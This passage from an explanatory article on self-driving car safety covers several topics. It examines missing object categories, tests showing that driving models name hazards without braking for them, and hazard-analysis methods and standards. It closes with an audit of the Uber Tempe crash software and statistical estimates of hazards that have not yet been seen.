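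Xu and colleagues describe six entries in detail. Three used vision-language models and scored 7.99, 7.74 and 7.56. Two that generated paths without language scored 7.78 and 7.72, and a small image network scored 7.54. The best entry used language, but another language-based entry scored only 0.02 higher than the small network. The entries also differed in training data and methods, so the scores don't measure what knowledge of words contributed.

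Waymo also used categories to choose the clips. It found most of them by applying rules for 11 types of scenario to labels from its own detection and tracking software, and people then removed the ordinary ones. A strange object that the software missed might never have triggered a rule. One of the 11 types reduces this risk somewhat, because it includes scenes that Waymo found by searching with Gemini, Google's vision-language model.

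Waymo's cars use a vision-language model in an advisory role. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road with otherwise clear lanes. An occupancy map would show room to pass, but the language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The company doesn't report how often this works. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that these models help with police hand signals, but are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to be used alone. Three months after that post, Waymo recalled its software over hand signals, although in the collision behind the recall the car seems to have interpreted the officer's instruction correctly and then failed to retain it.

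### Driving models without an object list

End-to-end models rely least on fixed categories, because they can drive without producing a list of objects. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It generates a short text that explains what the car should do and why, then a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that generates the path uses the language model's internal state as well as the text. Nvidia reports that the model's planned paths were up to 12 per cent more accurate in difficult cases than those of a version that only predicted paths, and that it left the road 35 per cent less often in simulation.

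The training data for the explanations still use fixed categories. The possible causes are open-ended, but annotators had to choose driving decisions from a list of 15, seven about speed and eight about steering, with at most one of each kind per clip. The list has no entry for staying put until a police officer gives a new signal, for example, so an annotator would have to label that as yielding or stopping.

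Waymo's main model passes learned numerical features between its parts, which are trained together, but it also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a road map. Waymo keeps these explicit outputs because they let separate software check a planned path, make large simulations practical and provide clear training signals. EMMA, an earlier Waymo research model, also produced paths and objects, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

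Other companies want fewer explicit steps. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems that they say can reason like people. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, responded in the article that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they could not meet its safety requirements. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in this position, because the standards it recommends favour a company with years of testing.

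### Naming a hazard without braking for it

A driving model that needs no object list should at least react to an object in its path. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, tested this by inserting a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes. They placed each object at a point the car would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds and changed nothing else, so any difference between the two planned paths came from the object. They compared how often the plans were safe with and without the object in view. The table gives the improvement, in percentage points, for objects two seconds ahead.

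| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nvidia | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Nvidia | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

DriveWAM and SimWAM build on video-generation models, and the other four build on vision-language models. In the best result in the table, for Alpamayo 1.5 and a standing pedestrian, 62 per cent of the plans were still unsafe. Pedestrians and cars are on every list of categories, and an ordinary detector with a fixed list found the inserted objects in 99.3 per cent of the edited front-camera images.

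Some of the Alpamayo failures look like a learned version of Uber's assigned goals. Alpamayo 1.5's texts described the inserted car as stationary in only 33 per cent of cases, and Alpamayo 2's in only 24 per cent. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the training data may have led the models to treat a vehicle ahead as moving. With pedestrians, the texts identified the hazard, but the planned path usually did not avoid it.

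*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at Nvidia, investigated why by giving Alpamayo 1.5 simulated scenes with and without an obstacle in the lane. In scenes with an obstacle, 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple classifier reading only the model's internal representation of the images could tell almost perfectly which scenes contained an obstacle. The model therefore had information about the obstacle, but this had little influence on the path it planned.

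Removing the car's own recent speed changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras, and the text had the least effect of all. When the team turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) also found that feeding in contradictory explanations, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration, left the paths almost identical. In an example from *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Alpamayo writes that the car will yield but plans a path in which it steers without slowing.

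Testing a single planned path might exaggerate the problem, since a real car replans many times a second. Cercola and colleagues therefore let the model replan in simulation as it approached a stopped car. In 24 scenes where it had to brake, it slowed somewhat but still hit the stopped car in 13.

Both teams also found partial remedies. Theodoridis and colleagues gave ReCogDrive a short round of extra training on edited scenes. It learned to brake hard, even in fully real scenes and for objects that were not in that training, with little harm to its ordinary driving. Cercola and colleagues left the model unchanged and added a term that pushes the planned path away from the obstacle during generation. When they estimated the obstacle's position from the model's internal data, the share of planned paths at new sites that hit the obstacle fell from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent. This fix restores something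 like an object list with one entry, which records the presence and position of a hazard.

### Where the categories come back

Elluswamy's answer to the problem of categories was that a car should avoid hitting anything. This is often possible at city speeds, and the Cruise car in San Francisco did brake for space that its software had identified only as occupied. On a freeway it may not be possible. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and decelerating at 7 metres per second squared needs 64 metres to stop, so if something knee-high appears 50 metres ahead, the car has to hit it or swerve. The car should drive straight on if the object is a paper bag, but brake hard or change lanes if it is a boulder. Even a perfectly accurate occupancy map doesn't help the car choose, because it shows only that the space is occupied.

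A damage score like Waymo's doesn't require naming the object, but it is still a judgement about what kind of thing the object is. Waymo's score for a utility pole was too low.

Prediction has a similar limit. A bollard and a child waiting at the kerb both have an occupancy flow of zero, but only the child may run into the road. A system that assumes both will stay still treats them the way Uber's system treated objects labelled "other". To do better, it has to learn which shapes can start to move, and those shapes form a category even if nobody names it.

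Many of the rules in the later recalls depend more on what a scene means than on which space is occupied. A coned-off lane and the road beside a school bus with its stop arm out are both empty, but a car shouldn't drive into either. Language models have an advantage here, because a phrase such as "a pickup towed at an angle" can express a relation that a single label can't. But they learn their distinctions from captions people write, and the Alpamayo experiments show that a correct description may hardly affect the car's path.

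Learned categories are also harder to inspect. The investigators in Tempe could read the rule that discarded an object's history. No written rule made Alpamayo plan mainly from its recent speed, so researchers had to discover this by removing one input at a time. Recorded driving would barely have revealed it. In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5 per cent of the planned paths ran into the object, because most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb and the self-driving car did not need to brake.

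Developers have three answers to this. According to a profile published with his 2022 talk, Elluswamy says that engineers can probe Tesla's end-to-end system for its reasoning and its understanding of 3D space. The classifier that detected Alpamayo's obstacles shows that probing works, but an engineer has to decide what to probe for. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that further training made the text and the path 37 per cent more consistent with each other, though later tests of Alpamayo 1.5 found that the link between them was still weak. Waymo relies on a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. This is the most convincing answer because it doesn't depend on explanations from the main model. But to apply traffic law, the layer has to recognise a school bus as a school bus, so its designers have to choose the right categories.

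Waymo's record suggests that this combination reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. According to Understanding AI, a model trained end to end already controlled the company's commercial cars when Waymo described its design in December 2025. The recalls over flooded roads, construction zones and closed lanes all came the following year. Waymo has not disclosed whether the main model, the language model or the checking layer was at fault in any of them.

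## Finding missing categories by structured analysis

A self-driving car can obey the law on school buses only if its software can tell a school bus from other traffic. Engineers can therefore list the categories a car needs by going through its legal duties and working out what it has to tell apart to meet them. They can also work out by analysis the conditions in which perception will fail, or trace what happens to an object whenever its label changes. They can do all this before a crash happens, but the evidence that it finds real gaps is uneven.

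### From legal duties to categories

Mori and colleagues derived their 49 categories from the German road traffic code, which they chose as an example. They assumed an ordinary car with no special rights and worked in five steps:

1. Attach each duty in the code to the objects it concerns. The rule that vehicles must let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing attaches "let them cross" to pedestrians. The carriageway in the same rule calls for no action, but the car must perceive it to follow the rule, so it gets the duty "perceive". Implicit duties count too, such as not hitting anything harmful.
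2. Group objects by their duties. A bus is a vehicle, so it inherits every duty that applies to vehicles. Objects with the same set of duties merge into one category.
3. Arrange the sets in a tree. Objects that call for no duty form the root, and each larger set goes below a smaller set that it contains. If several would fit equally well, the official penalties for breaking the duties settle the choice.
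4. Split categories where collisions differ. Cyclists and pedestrians are easier to injure than people in cars, some obstacles can hurt the car's passengers, and animals and children move erratically.
5. Add names for things that look different. Trees and walls can carry the same duties, but annotators need separate labels for them. These names come from the code and from public datasets.

With only three duties, the sets would nest like this:

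$$\{\text{perceive}\} \subset \{\text{perceive, avoid}\} \subset \{\text{perceive, avoid, let cross}\}$$

The fewest duties apply to the carriageway, more apply to trees and walls, and the most apply to pedestrians. Because trees and walls share the same duties, software can mistake a tree for a wall without breaking any, but if it mistakes a pedestrian for a wall, it doesn't apply the duty to let that person cross.

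Mori and colleagues report 49 legal and safety categories and 100 based on appearance. The longest lists in the datasets they compared had 23 classes for detecting objects and 66 for labelling pixels. The paper's subtotals add up to less than its totals. The 39 legal and 6 safety categories make 45, and the 55 names from the code and 25 from datasets make 80. Mori and colleagues don't explain the difference, but even 45 and 80 exceed the datasets' 23 and 66, respectively.

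The comparison with 23 detection classes is still less striking than it looks. About half of the legal categories are places and other things that a car can't collide with, such as built-up areas, and that nobody can sensibly draw a box around. Without those, roughly 20 legal categories and the 6 safety categories remain, which is close to the 23 in nuScenes and fewer than the 30 in Argoverse 2, a dataset outside the comparison. The distinctions the categories make matter more than their number. For example, the safety categories divide obstacles by whether hitting one is likely to injure somebody, which a label such as "debris" doesn't specify.

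The legal categories have an advantage over a list of familiar things because they apply to anything on the road. The German code doesn't list sofas, but a sofa in the lane is still an obstacle that the car must avoid. The software only has to judge how large and rigid the sofa is to put it in the right safety category.

The method's main weakness is that it leaves out attributes that change over time and relations between objects. Applied to Texas law, it would give school buses their own category because drivers must stop for them, but it would leave out the flashing lights that trigger this duty. It would also miss the link between a tow truck and the pickup it is towing, and the row of cones that closes a lane. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that a car needs such relations to work out whether a police officer, a traffic light or a sign takes precedence. Most of Waymo's recalls in 2025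 and 2026 involved relations or changing attributes like these.

The researchers also left out the different types of traffic sign, which could add more than 300 categories, and they don't know how much another country's law would change the result. They did not train a detector on their list or check it against any crashes. They say the list is based on argument and its usefulness for driving still needs to be validated.

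### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from how a system could deviate from its design. The chemical company ICI developed the method in the early 1970s for chemical plants. A team lists the parameters of each part of a plant and combines them with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, its flow and "too much", which together describe a possible deviation for the team to discuss. The paper notes that standard HAZOP has no guide words for an automated vehicle's tasks.

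Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, adapted the method to computer vision. They followed the information in a scene from the light source, through the air and off the objects, to the camera and the software. This gave them seven places where information can be lost, with 52 parameters between them. They combined each parameter with 17 guide words:

$$52 \times 17 = 884 \text{ combinations}$$

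At least three of the researchers worked through each of the seven places, and the exercise took a year. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings, so the final checklist has 947 entries. One entry applies "no" to an object's texture, which gives a blank surface on which software can't find matching points in two images. Another applies "spatial periodic" to the positions of objects, which gives identical things in a regular pattern that software may confuse with one another.

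Zendel and colleagues then tested the checklist on stereo vision, which measures depth by comparing images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and looked for them in three public datasets. They found 76 (about 26 per cent) in KITTI's street scenes, and 57 and 34 in two sets of indoor images. The relevant entries they didn't find in a dataset describe the test images it lacks.

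The experts also outlined the areas affected by the hazards, and the researchers compared the error rates of six stereo programs there with the rates for whole images. Every program had a higher error rate in the outlined areas on every dataset, by 5 to 123 per cent. Boxes of the same size in random places had error rates similar to those of whole images, so the size of the outlined areas doesn't explain the result.

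The KITTI results were the least steady, because the reference data come from a laser scanner that measures some of the same surfaces poorly. The scanner supplied depth for 46 per cent of all pixels but only 37 per cent of those in the marked areas. A dataset's reference data can therefore be weakest where the software most needs testing.

*Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) extended the test to nine stereo programs and more datasets. Images with listed hazards again tended to be harder. The study also listed test cases that the datasets still lacked. A later thesis, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, describes a checklist of more than 1,000 entries for finding gaps in test data.

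This is good evidence that guide words can find weak spots in a dataset. But the experiments tested depth measurement, and a program that measures the distance to an ostrich perfectly may still have no category for it. The same guide words can also be applied to object labels, and several of them then describe failures from earlier crashes and tests:

| Guide word | Deviation in how the software labels an object | Known case |
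|---|---|---|
| No | The object loses its label while it is still there | Pedestrian under the Cruise car |
| As well as | Two things move as one | Person pushing a bicycle |
| Part of | Only one section is in view | Articulated bus |
| Reverse | The object moves opposite to the way it faces | Wheelchair user pushing backwards |
| Spatial periodic | Repeated objects form a boundary | Cones closing a lane |
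| Temporal aperiodic | The label changes at irregular intervals | Tempe |

Anyone who already knows the cases can fill in the table easily. A team without that knowledge would write many more entries and have to guess which ones matter. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations explodes when analysts go into too much detail, and that the result depends heavily on their ability. Analysts also have to rely on their expertise to adapt the guide words to a new field, since no systematic procedure exists.

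What a team examines matters as much as the guide words it uses. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes a system as functions and the data and commands that pass between them. A team that examined only the functions in Uber's software could have found that the classifier and the path prediction each worked as designed, but missed that history was lost between them.

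### The search for triggering conditions

A car can be dangerous even when no part of it has broken. The international standard ISO 21448 covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires developers to search systematically for insufficiencies in how they specified or built the system, then identify triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. The standard also requires monitoring once the cars are in service.

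The towed pickup in Phoenix illustrates the terms. If the software assumed that every vehicle moves along its own long axis, that assumption would be an insufficiency in the specification, and a pickup towed at an angle would be the triggering condition. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) explains that a test scenario adds an operational situation. Here it could be a self-driving car approaching from behind in the lane that the pickup sticks out into. If somebody thought of a badly hitched load, an engineer could run that scenario in simulation before any self-driving car encountered one.

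*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software meant to reduce this dependence on human imagination. The software generates layouts containing conditions such as hidden objects, clutter and narrow passages, and runs them in Unity, a game engine. If the navigation software being tested breaks a safety limit, the program flags the layout as a previously unknown unsafe scenario and stores it so that engineers can repeat the test. This can reveal dangerous arrangements nobody had tried, but a simulator can place only the kinds of object its designers gave it, so the method is better suited to finding new combinations than new categories.

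Another method starts from the car's actions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts model the system's controllers, sensors and human operators, list commands that would be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one. One unsafe command is to drive on while a school bus is loading. An analyst looking for reasons the planner might issue it could find Waymo's rule about getting out of a priority vehicle's way.

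The same paper argues that AI components should undergo SOTIF analysis even when the industry's older functional-safety method gives them its lowest rating, which requires only ordinary quality management. This matters for categories because a classifier can cause harm without malfunctioning, by choosing the nearest label on its list as its designers intended.

### What standards and approval rules require

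Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, in April 2020. Under the standard, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe. The standard covers this argument rather than the vehicle's design. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman, one of its main contributors, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. According to UL, a testing company related to the publisher, the argument must make it credible that the car will detect and classify "relevant objects".

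The requirement's scope depends on what counts as "relevant". Uber's designers did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and a safety case based on the same assumptions could have treated such people as irrelevant. A good assessor would question this, because pedestrians do not always use crosswalks. The requirement gives an assessor grounds to ask about missing categories, but it can't guarantee that anyone will ask about the right one.

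Underwriters Laboratories has since revised the parts of UL 4600 most relevant to the crashes. The second edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), changed the requirements for object tracking. The third edition, which is still current, dates from 2023, the year the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after hitting her. It added requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether assessments under UL 4600 find missing categories. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which Koopman last updated in 2021, explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor must be independent but can work for the developer. The resulting report states how far the developer met the standard but doesn't reveal the safety case. The developer need not publish any technical details,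 so the public might never learn that an assessor found a gap and the company fixed it.

ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to AI in road vehicles, covers training data in more detail. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how developers can derive dataset requirements from the AI's safety requirements, and lists completeness among the properties the dataset needs. For example, if the car must yield to people crossing the road, the dataset needs to include people crossing with bicycles, prams and wheelchairs, and annotators need an instruction for each. But if the developer's description of the road includes no wheelchair users, a dataset without any can still count as complete.

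*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a related criticism of ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that somebody has already turned an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves while a human remains available to take over. Without those rates, an engineer can't tell how many confusions between a pedestrian and a pole are too many.

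*RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of how companies manage instructions for annotating driving data, finds that the instructions remain poorly defined and that developers have little guidance on improving them. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a standard way to specify them. The *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* proposes that developers disclose their labelling policy and other choices that affect what counts as an error, such as how they treat partly hidden objects. Its author accepts that the checklist can hardly be formalised.

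Official approval rules changed considerably in 2026. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles. On 24 June, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation combines a safety case with a safety management system, and that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It takes effect in every participating country that has not opted out, under the procedure in a July notice from the United Nations (2026).

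Under such rules, an approval authority can question a manufacturer's categories before the car goes on sale. The crashes and recalls in the earlier sections all happened in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The new regulation is too recent for anyone to know whether authorities will use the safety case this way.

### Auditing what happens when a label changes

Lists of categories and conditions can still miss a fault in the classification hand-off. An audit can look for such faults directly. For every label, the engineer writes down:

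- the goal that the software assigns
- the history that it keeps
- the motion that it assumes by default
- the response that it allows

The engineer then does the same for every change from one label to another. With n labels there are n(n − 1) possible changes, or 12 for Uber's four labels and 132 for Autoware's twelve. The audit should also cover objects that lose their label altogether and objects whose track passes from one sensor to another.

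One test follows from physics. A new label doesn't move the object, so it shouldn't change the object's measured motion. Let **v**⁻ be the estimated velocity just before the change and **v**⁺ the estimate just after it, from the same sensor readings. For any object moving faster than some minimum speed, the test requires

$$\|\mathbf{v}^{+} - \mathbf{v}^{-}\| < \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small tolerance. In particular, relabelling a moving object must never make it static.

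The test is easy to run because it needs no new driving. An engineer takes a recording of a person crossing a road, keeps the positions, and replaces the labels, first with a single constant label and then with labels that switch every few tenths of a second. Any difference between the two forecasts must come from the labels. A program can generate thousands of random label sequences and report each one that makes the system forecast a moving object as stationary.

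Always keeping the history would also cause errors, because trackers sometimes jump from one object to another, such as from a passing cyclist to a lamp post. If the software gave the lamp post the cyclist's speed, it might predict that the post would move into the road and make the car brake. The software should therefore drop the history when the new position doesn't fit the old motion, while a changed label is a much weaker reason to drop it.

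### Uber's rules under the audit

The NTSB described Uber's design in enough detail for a partial audit. The table covers objects in a traffic lane away from any crosswalk.

| Label | Goal | Forecast while the label holds | Forecast just after a change to this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Along the lane | Goal and past positions | Goal only |
| Bicycle | Along the lane | Goal and past positions | Goal only |
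| Pedestrian | None | May cross, judging by measured velocity | No goal and no history |
| Other | None | Static | Static |

Five checks on these rules, together with Uber's rules for braking, give the following results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| While a label holds, the forecast uses the measured motion | Passes for vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian; fails for "other" |
| Relabelling never makes a moving object static | Fails for every change to "other" |
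| After relabelling, at least one forecast continues the measured motion | Fails for all 12 changes |
| An object moving towards the car's path counts as a possible obstacle | Fails for "other" |
| A hazard that needs harder braking never gets weaker braking | Fails above 7 m/s² |

The third check fails in every case because the software discarded an object's history each time it changed the label. When it relabeled a person walking across the road as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted travel along the lane instead of sideways movement. When it changed the label to pedestrian, it had nothing to predict from until that label had held for a while.

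The log shows that the software performed worse than its written rules imply. It forecast no movement after reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle 4.2 seconds before impact and as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, although it should have assigned her a goal both times. An audit of the documents would have missed this, so engineers also have to test the software itself. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.9 metres in 2.6 seconds, and the lanes in Tempe were 4.1 metres wide, so a static forecast put her almost a full lane from where she would be.

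An audit that checked only label changes would also have missed the loss of tracking history 5.2 seconds before impact, when lidar took over from radar. That fault belongs in the row for tracks that pass between sensors.

The braking check fails because Uber's software suppressed braking above a threshold. The car could brake at once if avoiding a collision took 6.9 m/s² of deceleration, but it did nothing for a second if avoiding one took 7.1 m/s².

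### Allowing for hindsight

These failures are weak evidence that the audit works, because the checks were written with the Tempe crash in mind. An engineer at Uber in 2017 would have had many more rules to examine and no reason to start with these.

The treatment of "other" would probably have stood out, because anyone who filled in its row would have seen that the software assumed an unidentified object would stay still. The discarded history is harder to spot because it isn't part of any label's definition. It appears only if the audit has a column for history, and an engineer who had not read about Tempe might have left that column out. The physical argument for the test doesn't depend on the crash, but people often notice such arguments only after something has gone wrong.

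Finding a fault doesn't mean a company will fix it. Uber suppressed emergency braking on purpose, so its managers might have accepted the risk even if an audit had listed this as a failure. The company also knew about jaywalkers, but its software didn't assign them a goal.

Again in hindsight, the method would have helped in some of the other cases but not all. An audit that included lost labels would have led engineers to ask what the Cruise car did when it stopped tracking a pedestrian. Listing every response to "school bus" would have put Waymo's two conflicting rules side by side. But the audit would have missed the problem with the towed pickup, because the pickup's label could have stayed correct and the table doesn't record relations between vehicles.

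A fairer trial would fix the checks in advance, apply them to a system that has not yet crashed, and count both the faults that later appear and the false warnings. Autoware suits this because its code is public, and its documentation already suggests one possible fault. By default, the learned predictor SIMPL publishes no forecast for an object labelled UNKNOWN, so a cyclist whose label changes from bicycle to UNKNOWN would disappear from its output. The car may still avoid the cyclist by using the occupancy map, which an engineer could test by overwriting the label in a recording and checking whether the car still brakes.

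## Estimating from road data how much has not been seen

Engineers can audit only the rules and categories that have been written down, but driving on real roads also turns up things nobody thought of. During supervised testing, a person at the wheel can take over when the car meets one. Engineers can search the recordings for objects that don't fit the categories, then use the new kinds they find to estimate how much they have still not seen.

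### Searching test drives for gaps

The most direct sign is an object that the sensors register but no label fits. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes software that marks an object as possibly unknown when the detector's confidence falls below a threshold. This would miss the ostrich that was labelled a pedestrian with 84 per cent confidence, and any object the detector had not put a box around. Engineers can find some of the unboxed objects by listing the clusters of lidar points outside all the boxes. Najibi and colleagues did something similar for moving objects by using motion to label them automatically.

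A label that keeps changing is another warning. Madala and Do call a momentary lapse of this kind an "unknown known", because the model has learned enough to recognise the object, though the engineers may not know the cause until they look at the frame. In Tempe, the software changed Elaine Herzberg's label at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. A search for objects with three or more changes in five seconds would have found her, and perhaps earlier pedestrians with the same pattern. The search has to link detections by position, because if the software starts a new track whenever the label changes, a single object will look like several objects with stable labels.

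Sensors can also disagree, as when lidar detects an obstacle where the camera software finds empty road. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) extends this idea to the whole system by running two different autopilots in one vehicle and flagging the moments when they disagree. This works best if the two have different weaknesses, because systems that learned from the same labels may agree and both be wrong.

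Finally, engineers can let the software plan in the background while a person drives, and look for places where its plan differs from what the driver does. This can reveal a gap even when every object has the right label. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a 2026 essay by Koopman, gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop and then go once the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding it, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. A search for unknown objects would find nothing, because the person, the pole and the sign are all familiar. But a human driver would wait for the worker, so a software plan to drive on would show up as a difference.

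Most differences between what drivers do and what the car plans are harmless, since people speed and prefer different lanes. Engineers would have to filter for the ones that matter, such as a plan that enters a space the driver waited to enter. Human drivers also make mistakes. Four drivers passed the school bus in Austin before the Waymo car did, and comparing its plan with their driving would have shown no disagreement.

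### The Good–Turing estimate

Even as the list of discoveries grows, engineers need to know how much is missing from it. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023), who work at Bosch, compare the problem to a model of a universe with two planets. Better measurements make the model more accurate, but if there is a third planet, the model is wrong in a way that no measurement of the first two will fix. They call this "ontological uncertainty". They recommend watching for surprises in the field and, before deciding to release a product, estimating how many are still to come.

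Biologists and linguists have also had to estimate how much they have not seen. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Ronald Fisher and two colleagues used counts of rarely seen species to study the unseen part of an animal population, and how Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted treated Shakespeare's writings as a sample of the words he knew. The rare entries in a catalogue of observations are evidence about what is missing from it, even though the catalogue can look complete.

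The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns that evidence into a probability. If people have sorted n observations into kinds, and f₁ of those kinds appear exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next observation is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a test fleet has recorded a million unresolved tracks, which are tracked objects that the software could not label reliably. Reviewers sort them into kinds and find 120 that appear only once. The chance that the next unresolved track is of a new kind is about 120 / 1,000,000 = 0.00012. If the fleet records 10,000 such tracks a day, it should meet about 1.2 new kinds a day. *STADS* (2018), which applies the same statistics to software testing, uses the inverse of this chance as the expected wait for a new kind, here about 8,300 tracks, or 20 hours.

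The estimate works because a kind seen once is in nearly the same position as a kind not yet seen. Let kind x make up a share pₓ of all tracks. The probability that it is absent from the first n tracks and then turns up in the next one is pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ. Summed over all kinds, this gives the chance of something new. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, is

$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_x p_x (1-p_x)^{n-1}$$

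The terms of the two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pₓ), which is very close to 1 for a rare kind. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, which is one in a million in this example.

The calculation assumes that the observations are independent, and test drives can easily break that assumption. If the same dumped sofa lies beside a test route for a week, the cars may record it 40 times. The sofa then no longer counts as a single sighting, so the catalogue looks more complete than it is. Reviewers should count each physical object once.

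The rate of discovery also falls as the catalogue grows. The Good–Toulmin estimator forecasts how many new kinds will appear in further data by using f₂, the number of kinds seen twice, f₃ and so on. If t is the amount of new data divided by the amount already collected, then

$$\text{new kinds} \approx t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - t^4 f_4 + \dots$$

If f₂ is 50, f₃ is 20 and f₄ is 12, then for another half a million tracks, t is 0.5 and the forecast is 60 − 12.5 + 2.5 − 0.75, or about 49 new kinds. At a constant 1.2 a day, the fleet would have found 60. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) warns that the forecast can become unstable when t is above 1. For three million more tracks, the forecast is useless because the running total goes from 360 to −90, then 450, then −522. A company can therefore forecast roughly what doubling its test data would reveal, but not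 what ten years of service would.

Another estimator, from Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds, f₁²/(2f₂), which is 144 in this example. The true number could be far higher, because the same total probability of 0.00012 might be split among 144 kinds or among 100,000 much rarer ones.

### Why many rare kinds slow progress

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk to NASA, Koopman (2018) used two imaginary worlds to show why that number matters. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles (1.6 million kilometres). One world has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000, and all kinds within a world are equally common. In each world, a company drives a billion test miles and fixes every kind of surprise it meets. The table adds the number of kinds seen only once, calculated from Koopman's figures.

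| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different kinds seen | 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | Near 0% | About 99% |
| Distance between surprises after all the fixes | Tens of billions of miles | 1.01 million miles |

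In the second world the company has fixed almost ten times as many problems, yet its cars are only 1 per cent safer. To halve the rate of surprises there, it would have to meet half of the 100,000 kinds, which takes

$$100 \text{ billion} \times \ln 2 \approx 69 \text{ billion miles}$$

The whole Waymo fleet had driven 270 million autonomous miles by September 2026, about a 250th of that distance.

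Statisticians call a distribution like the second one heavy-tailed, because a large share of the total probability comes from events that are each very rare. Koopman's summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a self-driving car acceptably safe if the hazards it meets follow such a distribution. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards before launch might cost more than any company could afford, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

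Only data can show whether real roads are like this, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. His example also assumes that each fix covers one kind of surprise, but a well-chosen fix can cover thousands of rare kinds at once. For example, a rule to brake for anything large and solid in the lane covers sofas, refrigerators and fallen trees. Koopman accepts that such generalising helps, but in the 2026 essay he adds that extra training on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it. He also says that many rare situations are new combinations of ordinary things, which no rule about large objects would cover.

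Counting single sightings is one way to tell the two worlds apart. Both companies in the example recorded the same number of surprises, but single sightings made up almost none of one company's surprises and almost all of the other's. A company could make the same comparison with real test data.

### Published estimates for driving scenarios

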